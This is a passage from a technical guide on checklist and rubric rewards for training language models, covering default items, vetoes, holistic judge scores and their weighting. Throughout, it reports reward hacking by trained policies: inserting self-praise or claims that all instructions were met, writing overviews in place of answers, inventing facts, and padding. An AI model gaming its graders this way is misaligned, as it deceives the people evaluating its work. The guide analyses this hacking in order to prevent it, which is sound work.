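3. **Compare with the base model at every checkpoint.** The judge should come from a different model family than the training judge and should not see the checklist. Run each pair in both orders and record scores for separate qualities as well as the overall preference.
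4. **Score the held-out criteria** on the same answers.
5. **Measure length and count claims.** Record true, false and unverifiable claims separately.
6. **Read some answers.** Have people compare about 100 pairs at the checkpoint that the developer intends to release, after they have seen the results of the claim check.

With 400 prompts and no ties, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about five percentage points either way. A single checkpoint at 47% could therefore be noise, but a steady decline to 40% deserves attention. Having three judges compare each pair of responses in both orders takes 2,400 comparisons per checkpoint. To save money, a developer can use one judge throughout and add the other two when the win rate appears to start falling.

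The claim check needs care because the number of false claims in an answer can rise while the error rate per claim stays the same. Suppose 2% of a model's claims are false, independently of one another. An answer with 10 claims then has an 18% chance of containing at least one false claim, and an answer with 30 claims has a 45% chance. The longer answer is therefore more likely to mislead the user, a risk that the share of answers with at least one false claim measures directly.

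*Eat Your Precision* includes a usable prompt for checking medical claims. The judge goes through an answer roughly sentence by sentence and marks each one as correct, incorrect, uncertain or making no checkable claim. It would probably mark an invented lease clause as uncertain, because it doesn't have the lease. For tasks such as the landlord email, the prompt should have a separate category for facts the user never supplied. The choice of judge also matters. When *Eat Your Precision* tested five inexpensive judges on factual correctness, their correlation with a majority of frontier models ranged from 0.35 to 0.70.

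Answer length is only a rough warning sign. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), training with a health rubric shortened answers from an average of 683 tokens to 364, and the paper notes that short answers can still contain shortcuts. The landlord checklist has a word limit, so answers trained on it might drift without any noticeable change in length.

Several measurements together help to identify the cause of a problem:

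| Pattern across checkpoints | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The training judge's score rises, but a stronger judge's score on the same checklist does not | Judge error |
| Both checklist scores rise, but the rubric-free win rate and held-out criteria fall | Missing items |
| The win rate falls, but held-out criteria and false claims stay level | Padding, or the judge's own taste |
| False claims rise in step with total claims | Longer answers of the same accuracy |
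| False claims rise faster than total claims | Declining accuracy |

The first row needs a stronger judge that uses the training checklist. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), for example, runs such a check every 20 steps.

The developer should set a stopping rule in advance and confirm the chosen checkpoint on new prompts, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. *Autorubric* (2026) monitored a small run at ten checkpoints and picked the one with the highest rubric score, 0.039 above the base model. When a different judge graded fresh answers to the same prompts, the gain shrank to 0.023.

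## Adding default items to every checklist

When monitoring shows that checklists are missing a requirement, the simplest fix is to write it once and add it to every checklist. These default items suit requirements that always apply, such as not inventing facts. Several research teams have trained models with default items, usually after noticing that outputs from an early run gamed the checklist.

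### The universal requirement in RLCF

In early experiments for *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, models optimized for the checklist alone sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. For the tenant, a model might write a paragraph explaining that the email will ask for the repair, mention both earlier requests and stay polite. A lenient judge could give that paragraph credit for most of the checklist.

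Viswanathan and colleagues therefore added one "universal requirement" to every checklist and gave it the maximum importance weight of 100. To meet it, a response must directly address the request "without excessive or off-topic information", in a tone that suits the context, whether professional, friendly, formal or neutral.

The paper, including its appendices, does not compare training with and without this item, so the item's effect is unknown. Removing the item would not fully isolate its effect, because the judge's instructions repeat both of its parts as general criteria for scoring every item, and these would still influence the reward.

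The universal requirement also covers only some of what users leave unsaid. An email that cites the invented clause 14 can still be direct, on topic and suitably formal. In Grice's terms, the requirement covers Relation and parts of Quantity and Manner, but not Quality, the maxim about truth.

### Principles against observed tricks

The paper cites *SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) as precedent. *SALMON* trained a reward model that takes written principles as input along with the prompt and the response, so a developer can change what it rewards by editing the principles, without retraining it. The policy was getting undeserved reward for three habits: giving high-level advice instead of a concrete solution, praising its own answers, and over-explaining, for instance by adding similar examples after solving a math problem. *SALMON* added one principle against each habit.

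Their other choices may have encouraged the third habit. The principles behind the reward model included being educational and comprehensive, and answers to general questions earned a bonus for length.

Sun and colleagues call the three additions markedly effective but report no training run without them. They tested the reward model directly on pairs of responses, with one response in each pair known to be more helpful. To mislead the model, they inserted a sentence of self-praise, presumably into the worse response. With ordinary helpfulness principles, the model chose the better response 17.3% of the time. With the added principles, such as "The AI should avoid commenting its own response", it chose correctly 89.8% of the time.

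Without the inserted sentence, the model with the added principles was right on only 69.8% of pairs, so its high score came mostly from spotting self-praise. The test shows that a specific default can strongly change how a judge scores an easily visible fault. The added principles lowered accuracy only slightly, since ordinary helpfulness principles gave 72.1% on the same pairs.

Truthfulness was harder to achieve. One of the reward model's principles required factual information, and reinforcement learning raised the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, from 89% to 98%. But the trained model still sometimes made up information. Sun and colleagues suspect that the reward model's limits are the cause and suggest connecting the reward model to fact-checking tools.

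Before checklist rewards, some systems applied a fixed set of principles to all prompts. In the RLCF paper, Viswanathan and colleagues cite two from 2022, Constitutional AI and DeepMind's dialogue agent Sparrow. In Constitutional AI, a model used principles to decide which of two responses was better, and a reward model trained on those decisions then scored responses without the principles in its input. Viswanathan and colleagues object that relying on such principles alone assumes a fixed set can be comprehensive. Default checklist items don't need to be comprehensive, because the extracted items cover the particular request.

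### Anti-hacking criteria in RIFL and Rubric Anchors

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,645 prompts with expert-written criteria and a training method called Rubric-based Instruction-Following Learning (RIFL). In RIFL, which is close to checklist extraction, one fine-tuned model writes criteria from each prompt and another judges whether a response meets them. Early in the experiments, the model being trained learned to add claims such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge into giving credit.

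The researchers added two criteria to every training prompt. The first requires a clean response "without any weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation". The second requires a complete response that does not end mid-sentence.

He and colleagues report that these criteria fully solved the problem, but their evidence is a qualitative comparison with one printed example. In the example, a kindergarten teacher asks for up to five jokes about the numbers 1 to 10. Without the criteria, the model annotates the jokes with the requirements they met, then revises and repeats the whole set. With the criteria, it writes five jokes and stops. Neither criterion covers whether a joke is funny, and one of the five is "What has 3 apples and is happy?", with an answer that begins "A trio of tasty treats".

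Another example suggests that a default item's usefulness depends on how well the judge enforces it. When He and colleagues used a judge without fine-tuning, the policy wrote an invitation to a child's party, then repeatedly rewrote it to get the number of exclamation points right. The paper does not specify whether that run included the two criteria, but if it did, the judge failed to enforce them.

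With all of RIFL applied, Llama 4 Maverick met every criterion on 58.1% of AdvancedIF prompts, up from 51.4%. The benchmark avoids prompts that overlap with factuality, so this gain is not evidence that responses became more truthful.

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, worked with more than 10,000 rubrics. They analyzed the model's outputs to identify hacking behaviors, such as sycophancy, and added defense rubrics to penalize them. In an outside test reported in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), their released model beat its base model on several open-ended benchmarks, especially Arena-Hard, but did worse on IFEval and IFBench, which test instruction following. These results reflect the whole training method and do not show the effect of the defense rubrics alone.

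None of these studies measured what a default item about truth or safety adds to an extracted checklist. The nearest evidence comes from *Eat Your Precision*, where reweighting absence items helped only a little on medical prompts. A builder can test this by training two policies on checklists that differ only in the default item, with a few random seeds each, and comparing the policies on held-out criteria.

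### Choosing and wording the items

Good candidates come from two places: the unstated requirements that a coverage audit finds missing on many prompts, and the tricks that appear in early training outputs. The second source alone is too narrow, because people notice self-praise much more easily than a plausible false citation. A candidate is worth adding if it meets three conditions:

- Users would reject a response for failing it on nearly every kind of prompt.
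- The policy sometimes fails it, or might start to during training.
- The judge can check it with the information it has.

Whether an item meets the third condition often depends on its wording. A judge without access to the lease cannot check whether clause 14 exists, but it can check whether the tenant mentioned such a clause.

| Requirement | Hard to check | Easier to check |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Is the response accurate? | Does every detail about the user's own situation come from the user's message? |
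| Helpfulness | Is the response helpful? | Could the user act on the response without asking for the main thing again? |
| Safety | Is the response safe? | Is all the advice safe to follow exactly as written? |
| Coherence | Is the response coherent? | Is this the finished piece the user asked for, not a description of it? |

The correctness item in the last column covers invented personal facts but not false statements about the world, such as a reference to a nonexistent law. Those need a second item and preferably a judge that can look things up. The coherence item targets the overviews that Viswanathan and colleagues saw, but contradictions would need a separate item.

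The default set should also stay small. *AMARIS* (2026), a system that revises rubrics during training, separates a fixed set of anchor items from an adaptive set. Its instructions forbid adding an adaptive item that repeats an anchor. Two items that both check for invented facts give that requirement twice the intended weight.

### How much weight to give

If the builder adds an item against invented facts to the landlord checklist and weights it the same as the other four, both emails score 0.80. Email A is accurate but too long, so it fails the length item. Email B is the right length but cites the invented clause, so it fails the new item. The default item removes B's lead but doesn't put A ahead.

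At double weight, the total is six. A earns five of the six points and scores 0.83, while B earns four and scores 0.67.

If every listed item has a weight of 1 and the default item against invention has a weight of *w*, one invention lowers the score as much as missing *w* listed items. The builder can set *w* by asking how many stated requirements a user would give up to avoid an invention. The tenant can shorten an email in a minute but might never notice a false citation, so a weight of at least two seems reasonable.

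An unreliable judge requires more weight. If the judge misses a fraction *m* of inventions and never accuses an honest email, A beats B on average only when

$$w>\frac{1}{1-m}$$

A judge that misses half of the inventions would thus need a weight above two merely to put A ahead.

More weight also has a cost. Take the earlier mix of 70% A, 10% B and 20% C, the email that meets all four items and invents nothing. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with *β* at 0.1 and a perfect judge, gives these shares:

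| Default item | A: accurate, too long | B: invented clause | C: no faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| None | 16% | 28% | 56% |
| Equal weight | 31% | 4% | 65% |
| Double weight | 39% | 1% | 60% |

Even at equal weight, inventions become rarer than before training, because B now scores lower than C. Doubling the weight nearly eliminates them but leaves more overlong emails, because each listed item is now a smaller part of the total. The percentages would differ under GRPO, which rescales rewards within each group.

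A default item with a fixed weight also has less influence on longer lists. With a weight of 100, RLCF's universal requirement would make up 36% of the total weight for a request to write a sentence with the word "dense", which has two extracted items weighted 100 and 75. It would make up 19% for the dyspraxia question, whose five extracted items add up to 420. To keep the default's share at one third, a builder can give it half the combined weight of the extracted items.

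In their medical and science rubrics, Gunjal and colleagues reserved the label "Essential" for critical facts and safety checks whose omission invalidates a response, and treated concision as optional. The same ordering makes sense for default items. In RLCF, by contrast, directness and tone received the maximum weight, and no default item covered truth.

### When a default item does nothing or does harm

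A GRPO update depends only on how the responses in a group compare with one another, so an item that all of them pass or all of them fail has no effect on it. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, similarly note that an item's fixed points encode how much it should count, not how strongly it separates the current responses.

A saturated item may still be worth keeping because it penalizes failures if the policy starts to regress. If 1% of responses fail the item independently, about 85% of groups of 16 will contain no failure and provide no training signal from it. But when one response fails in a group whose scores are otherwise equal, that response's advantage is −3.87, whatever the item's weight.

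When one item covers several requirements, its score doesn't show which one the response failed. RLCF's universal requirement combines directness, relevance and tone, although the same paper recommends that each item cover a single aspect. With a yes/no judge, a complete email in the wrong tone would fail this item, and so would a polite overview given in place of the email. If a response had both faults, the policy would get no credit for fixing only one. RLCF's scale from 0 to 100 allows partial credit, but a score of 50 still doesn't identify the fault.

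A response can satisfy a vague item with boilerplate text, such as a stock disclaimer in the case of the medical rubrics used by Mahmoud and colleagues. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that items requiring such safety statements carried 8.4% of the weight in those rubrics. Adding "always consult a professional" to the tip to run an outdoor gas heater in a bedroom would not make the tip any safer.

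The last problem is that a default item can contradict the instruction. RIFL's criterion against self-evaluation would penalize a useful answer if a user asked the model to check its work against a list. Sun and colleagues gave a bonus to responses in the language of the prompt, because weak models sometimes answered non-English prompts in English. Without exceptions, that bonus would favor an English reply to "Translate to Spanish". RIFL's reward is 1 if a response meets every criterion and 0 otherwise, so when a default contradicts the instruction, every response that follows the instruction gets 0.

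Training logs can reveal all of these problems if they record each item's verdict for every response, grouped by prompt.

| Problem | Sign in the logs | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated item | Nearly all groups have identical verdicts | Keep it as a guard, or make the wording stricter |
| Item that nobody passes | Zero passes in most groups | Check the judge, then use a graded scale |
| Compound item | The judge gives unrelated reasons for failures, or scores settle in the middle | Split the item and divide its weight |
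| Vague item | The pass rate jumps as one stock sentence spreads | Name the fault, then regrade responses with the sentence removed |
| Contradictory item | On some prompts, responses that pass the extracted items fail the default | Write an exception, or switch the item off for those prompts |

An average pass rate is not enough to judge how strong the signal is. A rate of 50% could come from mixed verdicts in every group, which give a strong signal, or from half the prompts passing completely and half failing completely, which gives no signal.

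The judge should use only the prompt to decide whether a default item applies. If it decides separately for each response, the policy can avoid an item about accurate citations by citing nothing, even when the user needs sources.

### Always-on items and items selected by prompt type

A default safety item covers prompts that nobody recognized as risky. A request for an email about heating does not look like a safety prompt, but the response might recommend a dangerous gas heater. If a classifier adds the safety item only for prompts it labels dangerous, safety has zero weight for every prompt it misses.

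But default items can make responses worse where they don't fit. In a proof of concept, Sun and colleagues trained policies with different sets of principles and gave them a multiple-choice test. The policy trained on harmlessness principles scored 93% on harmlessness and 86% on helpfulness, while the one trained on helpfulness principles scored 88% on harmlessness and 92% on helpfulness.

*SALMON*'s main training paired each prompt with three principles drawn at random from the general list. The researchers made a principle about consistent reasoning more likely to be drawn for reasoning prompts, and one about ethics more likely for prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. They also rewarded length on general questions (with a coefficient of +5.0) and penalized it on reasoning questions (−2.0). They list better selection of principles as future work, because a principle's effectiveness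 can depend on the task.

Compute is another reason to be selective about default items. RLCF uses 130,000 instructions, with two responses per instruction and 25 scores per item for each response, so adding one default item to every checklist requires 6.5 million more judge scores. RIFL's judge checks a whole checklist in one call, so an extra item adds much less compute.

It makes sense for every checklist to include checks for invented facts, dangerous advice and unfinished work, with any exceptions written into the items. Requirements that apply to one kind of task, such as working code or real citations, can be added only for prompts of that kind. When wrongly omitting an item would have serious consequences, the builder should include it and let the judge decide whether it applies.

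### Positive items and penalties

A checklist builder can award points to a response with no made-up claims or deduct the same points from a response that has them. In a plain weighted sum under GRPO, the two are equivalent because the rewards differ only by a constant and a scale factor. The equivalence fails if the total cannot fall below zero, because a response already at zero receives no further penalty for another false claim.

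An item's wording can matter even when it doesn't change how the score is calculated, because a judge may misread a prohibition. Sun and colleagues included negated principles when training their reward model and found that this helped it interpret instructions about what to avoid. With a judge that hasn't had this training, the builder should test the positive and negative phrasings on the same faulty responses and keep the more reliable one.

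A stronger penalty is a veto. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the ordinary reward by the verdict on each of its anti-hacking items, so violating any of them reduces the reward to zero:

$$r_{\text{veto}}(y)=r(y)\prod_{j\in\text{anti-hacking}}c_j(y)$$

If the item against invented facts has a veto, A keeps its 0.80 and B gets 0, so its weight no longer has to be high enough to separate them. RIFL's all-or-nothing reward would give both emails 0 because A fails on length, and the policy would learn nothing from that pair.

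He and colleagues nevertheless found that the all-or-nothing reward worked best on their benchmark, with 58.1% compared with 53.6% for a reward based on the fraction of criteria met. The benchmark counts only responses that meet every criterion, which favors a reward built on the same rule. They also report 55.7% for an equal mixture of the two rewards, but the three category scores for that mixture average 52.8%.

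Vetoes magnify the judge's mistakes. If three veto items each wrongly fail 5% of good responses, and the errors are independent, about 14% of good responses lose their entire reward. Vetoes are therefore best for faults that the judge rarely misidentifies, such as a response that breaks off mid-sentence. If the judge often errs on an item, as it may with invented facts, it is safer to give that item a heavy weight in the sum. Attaching failure clauses to groups of items is a compromise that changes how scores are combined across the whole list.

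## Adding a holistic judge score

A default item covers only a requirement that someone thought of in advance. A holistic score, one overall grade for the response, can in principle be lowered for any fault the judge notices, even one nobody listed. The builder keeps the checklist and adds this grade to the reward. The judge sees only the prompt and the response. Having a judge read the whole checklist and give one score is a different method, which combines the checklist items.

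### What training on constraints alone costs

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train models on ordinary prompts with added constraints that short programs can check, such as a maximum number of sentences. The reward counted only those constraints and not whether the response did the task, which makes it an extreme case of an incomplete checklist.

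For Tülu 3 8B, a model that had already been through preference tuning, scores changed as follows:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (constraints seen in training) | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench (new constraints) | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval (ordinary requests, whole responses compared) | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.7 | 66.4 |

The paper describes the harm to other benchmarks as slight, but the model lost more than a third of its AlpacaEval score. Its example of a conflict between the task and a constraint is a request for a tiramisu recipe that never uses the same word twice. Many models prioritize the recipe, while models trained on constraints tend to prioritize the constraint.

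In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) measured the loss more directly. They trained five model configurations on the same kind of reward and had GPT-5.6 Sol grade how well each response answered the underlying request. The average grade fell from 4.51 out of 10 to 2.96, while the rate of meeting IFBench constraints rose from 27.0% to 44.9%. Large models can fail in the same way. When a constraint required exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," to a request it answered well without the constraint.

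Extracted checklists usually include the task itself, so they should do less damage than this. But the results show how far general quality can fall when nothing in the reward protects it. Pyatkin and colleagues suggest adding a preference reward model to balance the constraints. The training of GLM-4.5 (2025), an open-weight model, likewise combined rules with a reward model and a critique model. Guo and colleagues object that adding a reward model trades instruction following against general ability without removing the cause of the hacking. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the two scores and their relative weights.

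### How the sum changes the ranking

Let *c* be the checklist score, *h* the holistic score and *α* the weight of the holistic score. The simplest combination is

$$r(y)=c(y)+\alpha\,h(y)$$

In the landlord example, the checklist gives 0.75 to email A, which is accurate but too long, and 1.0 to email B, which cites the invented clause. Suppose the judge gives A a holistic score of 0.9 and B only 0.4. Their rewards are 0.75 + 0.9*α* and 1.0 + 0.4*α*, so A overtakes B only when *α* exceeds 0.5. In general, the response with the better holistic score wins when

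$$\alpha>\frac{c_B-c_A}{h_A-h_B}$$

The numerator is B's lead on the checklist, and the denominator is A's lead in the judge's scores. If the judge penalized B less and gave it 0.8, the threshold would rise to 2.5. If the judge missed the invention and gave both emails 0.9, no value of *α* would put A ahead.

Inventions can become rarer at a lower weight than 0.5, because B also competes with C, the email that meets all four items and invents nothing. Give C a holistic score of 0.95 and start from the earlier mix of emails. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with *β* at 0.1 and the reward divided by 1 + *α* to keep it between 0 and 1, gives these shares:

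| Weight *α* | A: accurate, too long | B: invented clause | C: no faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| 0 | 16% | 28% | 56% |
| 0.25 | 27% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 5% | 61% |
| 1 | 43% | 2% | 55% |

When the judge score has a weight of 0.25, training no longer makes invented clauses more common, although B still outranks A. Higher weights remove more invented clauses but leave more overlong emails, and a heavier default item has the same trade-off. The judge score doesn't require anyone to write an item about invented clauses, but the judge has to detect them without instructions to look for them.

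### The hybrid reward

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* tests such a combination in detail. Before training, GPT-5 writes a list of weighted items for each prompt, and a smaller model writes programs for any constraints that code can check. The paper calls these lists rubrics, but they are checklists in the sense used here because GPT-5 derives each one from the prompt alone.

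During training, each response gets up to three scores between 0 and 1:

- The checklist score, *s<sub>r</sub>*, is the weighted average of the items. A judge marks each item "yes", "part" or "no", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0.
- The global score, *s<sub>g</sub>*, is a grade from 0 to 10 for the whole response, divided by 10. The same judge model gives it without using the list.
- The code score, *s<sub>c</sub>*, is the share of the programs that the response passes.

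The reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}\dfrac{s_r+s_c+\alpha s_g}{2+\alpha} & \text{if the prompt has code checks}\\[2ex]\dfrac{s_r+\alpha s_g}{1+\alpha} & \text{if it has none}\end{cases}$$

The global score matters for unstated requirements because the checklist may not cover them. The instructions for writing items rule out vague ones such as "overall high-quality response", and they call for an item against fabrication only where the prompt seems to invite it. A request for an email about heating probably would not get such an item, so the global score would be the only part of the reward that could penalize an invented clause.

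For the landlord email, however, that part is too weak. Code can check the word limit, which may well appear on the checklist too, so A has a code score of 0 and B has 1. With *α* at 1, A's reward is (0.75 + 0 + 0.9)/3 = 0.55, while B's is (1 + 1 + 0.4)/3 = 0.80. A overtakes B only when *α* exceeds 2.5, because the word limit alone carries as much weight as the whole checklist. A builder could avoid that by counting each code check as a single item.

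The researchers set *α* to 1 when they use the reward to rank existing responses. During reinforcement learning they reduce it in a straight line:

$$\alpha_t=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{t}{800}\right)$$

Here *t* is the training step, and the runs last about 800 steps, so the global score has almost no influence by the end. They reason that early responses differ widely in helpfulness and coherence, whereas later ones are so similar overall that the global score separates them poorly. They did not compare this schedule with a constant weight.

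The schedule is a questionable choice for anyone who wants the global score to protect unlisted quality. It keeps rewarding listed items until the last step but drops the global score after step 400. With a simple sum of checklist and holistic scores, A would outrank B until then, and B would outrank A afterward. Similar global scores are also a weak reason to remove the weight, since scores that barely differ have little effect on the ranking, except through noise.

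### What the ablations show

To find out what each part of the reward contributes, the researchers removed parts and measured how often the rest still picked the better response on RewardBench v2. They did this with two judges.

| Reward | Overall, Qwen3.5-35B | Factuality | Safety | Overall, Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist only | 77.0 | 69.4 | 84.1 | 72.2 |
| Global only | 80.0 | 76.8 | 90.5 | 66.3 |
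| Checklist and code | 77.8 | 69.1 | 84.1 | 73.8 |
| Global and code | 80.7 | 76.6 | 90.5 | 68.3 |
| Checklist and global | 84.7 | 79.7 | 92.2 | 76.5 |
| All three | 85.1 | 79.5 | 92.2 | 78.1 |

The factuality and safety columns are for the stronger judge, Qwen3.5-35B. Adding the global score to its checklists raised factuality by 10.3 points and safety by 8.1, as expected if the global score reflects faults that the checklists omit. With the weaker judge, the global score alone did worse than the checklist alone, but adding it to the checklist raised the overall result by 4.3 points. Some of this gain may come from breaking ties, because a short list of items with three possible marks gives many responses the same score.

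The global score also made up for poorer checklists. When an open-weight model wrote the items instead of GPT-5, the checklist-only result fell by 2.0 points, but the result with all three scores fell by only 0.6.

Ranking finished responses is easier than training on a reward because no policy is adapting to the judge's weaknesses. The training ablation used a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and varied only the reward.

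| Reward in training | IFEval | IFBench | WritingBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.1 | 13.4 | 50.4 | 40.3 |
| Checklist only | 64.7 | 18.9 | 57.9 | 47.2 |
| Checklist and global | 65.7 | 19.3 | 58.4 | 47.8 |
| All three | 69.2 | 21.3 | 59.3 | 49.9 |

Here the global score added 0.6 points to the average, compared with 2.1 for the code checks. On IFEval and WritingBench, its gains were no larger than the standard deviation across repeated runs of the checklist-only model. The declining weight may be one reason, since *α* averaged only about 0.5. Another may be that two of the three benchmarks test stated constraints and none tests truth or safety. The experiment therefore does not show whether training with the global score protects qualities the checklist omits.

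The overall results of training are somewhat reassuring. Three ordinary users compared 150 pairs of responses from the 7-billion-parameter model before and after training with all three scores. Their majority vote favored the trained model in 50.7% of pairs and the original in 8.7%, with the rest tied. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel of judges found the opposite after rubric training in medicine. But the users did not judge a model trained without the global score, and people without expert knowledge can easily miss a false claim.

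A holistic score adds little computation to grading. If a judge checks eight items separately, it makes eight calls per response, and the holistic score adds a ninth. When the researchers graded responses while others were still being generated, all the judging together lengthened a training step from 313 to 449 seconds, or to 337 seconds with a faster judge. These times assume that the judge has its own processors.

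### Gates and tie-breakers

A holistic score can also act as a gate that withholds the checklist reward from any response below a quality threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, B's holistic score of 0.4 reduces its reward to zero, and A keeps its 0.75. The builder doesn't need to decide how many checklist items an invention is worth. But a gate ignores differences in holistic score on either side of the threshold, so a response that barely passes gets the same reward as an excellent one with the same checklist score.

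A gate is also sensitive to noise. Suppose the judge's grades for the same email vary with a standard deviation of 0.2. B would then pass the gate about 31% of the time and receive its full reward of 1.0 each time. Averaging several grades makes such mistakes less frequent. The threshold also has to suit the policy. If every response in a group falls below it, they all get zero and the policy learns nothing from that group.

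A more cautious option is to use the holistic score only as a tie-breaker between responses with the same checklist score. With four equally weighted items, different checklist scores are at least 0.25 apart, so any *α* below 0.25 only breaks ties. The tie-breaker ranks C above B but never A above B. It therefore suits a builder who trusts the items more than the judge, and it helps only if the policy sometimes writes a response that satisfies the list honestly.

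Yoon and colleagues use both ideas without a judge. Their method, CALIF, estimates quality from how probable the response would be if the user had made the request without the constraints. Before training, the original model writes one response with the constraints and one without. The method computes the average log-probability per token of each, given the request alone, and these two values become the lower and upper cut-offs:

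| Probability of the new response, given the request alone | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below the lower cut-off | Share of constraints met |
| Between the cut-offs | Share of constraints met, plus 0.1 if that share is above zero |
| Above the upper cut-off | 0 |

The upper cut-off is a gate, needed because a policy rewarded for probability alone learned to write repetitive, highly predictable text. The bonus works as a tie-breaker. The training prompts had at most five constraints, each worth at least 0.2, so a bonus of 0.1 never outweighs meeting one more constraint.

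CALIF kept the average quality grade at 4.59, slightly above the 4.51 before training. It raised constraint satisfaction to 34.6%, a gain less than half as large as the one from rewarding constraints alone. On three benchmarks with broader grading criteria, the CALIF models beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while the models rewarded only for constraints did so in 14.

This is the clearest evidence that a second signal can prevent general quality from falling during training. However, it comes from constraints checked by programs. The probability of a text is also a poor indicator of whether it is true. "Clause 14 of our lease" is a likely phrase in a letter to a landlord, so CALIF would probably not penalize it.

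### Reward models and plain judges on their own

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* proposes a trained reward model as the second signal, while the hybrid reward uses a general-purpose model as judge. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* compares both kinds of signal with checklists, but it trains on each signal separately, not on a mixture. The judge in this comparison was the same 72-billion-parameter model that graded the checklists. It used nearly the same prompt and the same 25 samples per score, but had no checklist.

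| Reward in training | FollowBench, all constraints met | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.4 | 33.5 | 36.2 | 51.3 |
| Checklist | 75.3 | 36.2 | 37.1 | 54.6 |
| Skywork reward model | 69.5 | 44.8 | 41.5 | 55.1 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.4 | 37.6 | 38.1 | 50.8 |
| Plain judge | 70.3 | 28.8 | 33.4 | 51.0 |

Skywork produced by far the largest gain on AlpacaEval but made the model worse at meeting every constraint on FollowBench, while the checklist improved both. A mixture is attractive because each signal is strong where the other is weak. Builders worried about safety have another reason to consider a reward model, since Skywork's widest lead over checklist scoring on RewardBench was on safety.

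Part of Skywork's gain seems to come from length. On AlpacaEval, the gain was 11.3 points in the ordinary scores but 5.3 in the length-controlled scores, which adjust for the judge's preference for long responses. Style does not explain the whole gain, however, since on Arena-Hard it rose from 3.8 to 7.5 points when the benchmark controlled for style.

Reward models can also give very different scores to equally acceptable responses. For the request to write a sentence with the word "dense", Skywork gave 33.1 to a sentence about a dense forest and 8.0 to one about a dense layer of vegetation. If a builder added Skywork's score to the checklist, the policy would learn from that difference even though the user would be content with either sentence.

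The plain judge erred in the opposite direction, giving 100 to both Spanish translations of the greeting, including the garbled one that the same model scored 0 when it had the checklist. Because the judge missed the fault, its holistic score did not help rank the two responses. The judge is not always this lenient, since it gave 0 to an answer about dyspraxia that broke off into unrelated Chinese text.

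Training on the plain judge alone lowered the AlpacaEval score by 4.7 points. But in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, a policy trained only on the global score improved by 7.5 points on IFEval and 2.8 on WritingBench. The second study used a newer judge, and the judge's strength may explain some of the difference, though the studies also differ in many other ways.

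### How much depends on the judge

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained Cohere's Command R7B on prompts with constraints, using either a checklist extracted by DeepSeek-R1 or a single yes/no verdict on the whole response. They also varied the judge, using either GPT-OSS-20B or the larger GPT-OSS-120B.

| Reward | IFEval, 20B judge | IFEval, 120B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 84.20 | 85.00 |
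| Single verdict | 80.80 | 85.58 |

The model scored 73.89 before training. Checklists were clearly better with the weaker judge, but the two methods were about equal with the stronger one.

Their explanation is that averaging several verdicts reduces variance. A single yes/no verdict has a variance of up to 0.25. If the judge's errors on different items are independent, the average of *K* verdicts has a variance of at most 1/(4*K*), or about 0.06 for four items. A stronger judge makes fewer errors, so it benefits less from averaging. In practice the errors are partly correlated, so averaging reduces the variance less.

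The single verdicts looked surprisingly poor when Dash and colleagues compared them with the results of exact programs. Even the larger judge approved only 55% of the responses that met every constraint, and it also approved 29% of those that broke at least one.

A judge that approves a response that breaks a constraint is simply mistaken, which is the reason to keep the checklist. If it rejects a response that meets every constraint, it may also be mistaken, or it may have found a fault outside the constraints. The paper's example is a request for two science fiction books, followed by a set closing phrase. A response that lists *1984* and *Brave New World* passes both programs, but a judge might reject the books as political fiction. Extracted checklists often lack this kind of content check. However, many readers would count both books as science fiction, so a holistic score can reflect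 the judge's opinions as well as its knowledge.

Dash and colleagues evaluated the trained models on IFEval and mathematics, and with both judges, checklists did better than single verdicts. Neither test checks ordinary responses for invented facts or dangerous advice. The results support using a strong judge for the holistic score, but they do not measure how well that score enforces unstated requirements.

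### Setting the weight

A holistic score is most useful when the judge can recognize the missing requirement from the prompt and response alone. For example, it can detect that an outline is not an email or that two sentences contradict each other. It is less reliable at catching a plausible false citation, where a default checklist item about unsupported details helps it more. If the judge misses the invented clause half the time and gives B the same 0.9 as A in those cases, the average gap between their holistic scores shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25, and the weight needed to put A ahead doubles to 1.

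A low weight may not prevent length or style bias. Suppose every response in a GRPO group satisfies the whole checklist, and the judge grades padded ones 0.05 higher. Because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, the weight *α* cancels out, and the padded responses get the same advantage whether it is 1 or 0.01. Once the policy has learned to satisfy the checklist, the judge's bias therefore determines which responses are reinforced.

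The hybrid reward avoids this by subtracting the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation, then multiplying by 6. With *α* at 1 and no code checks, the same bias gives advantages of only +0.075 and −0.075 in a group of two, instead of +1 and −1. In a diagnostic run, this version also learned faster and reached a higher reward. A builder who keeps the usual GRPO formula can instead round holistic scores to coarse steps to remove trivial differences.

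The weight itself should come from examples:

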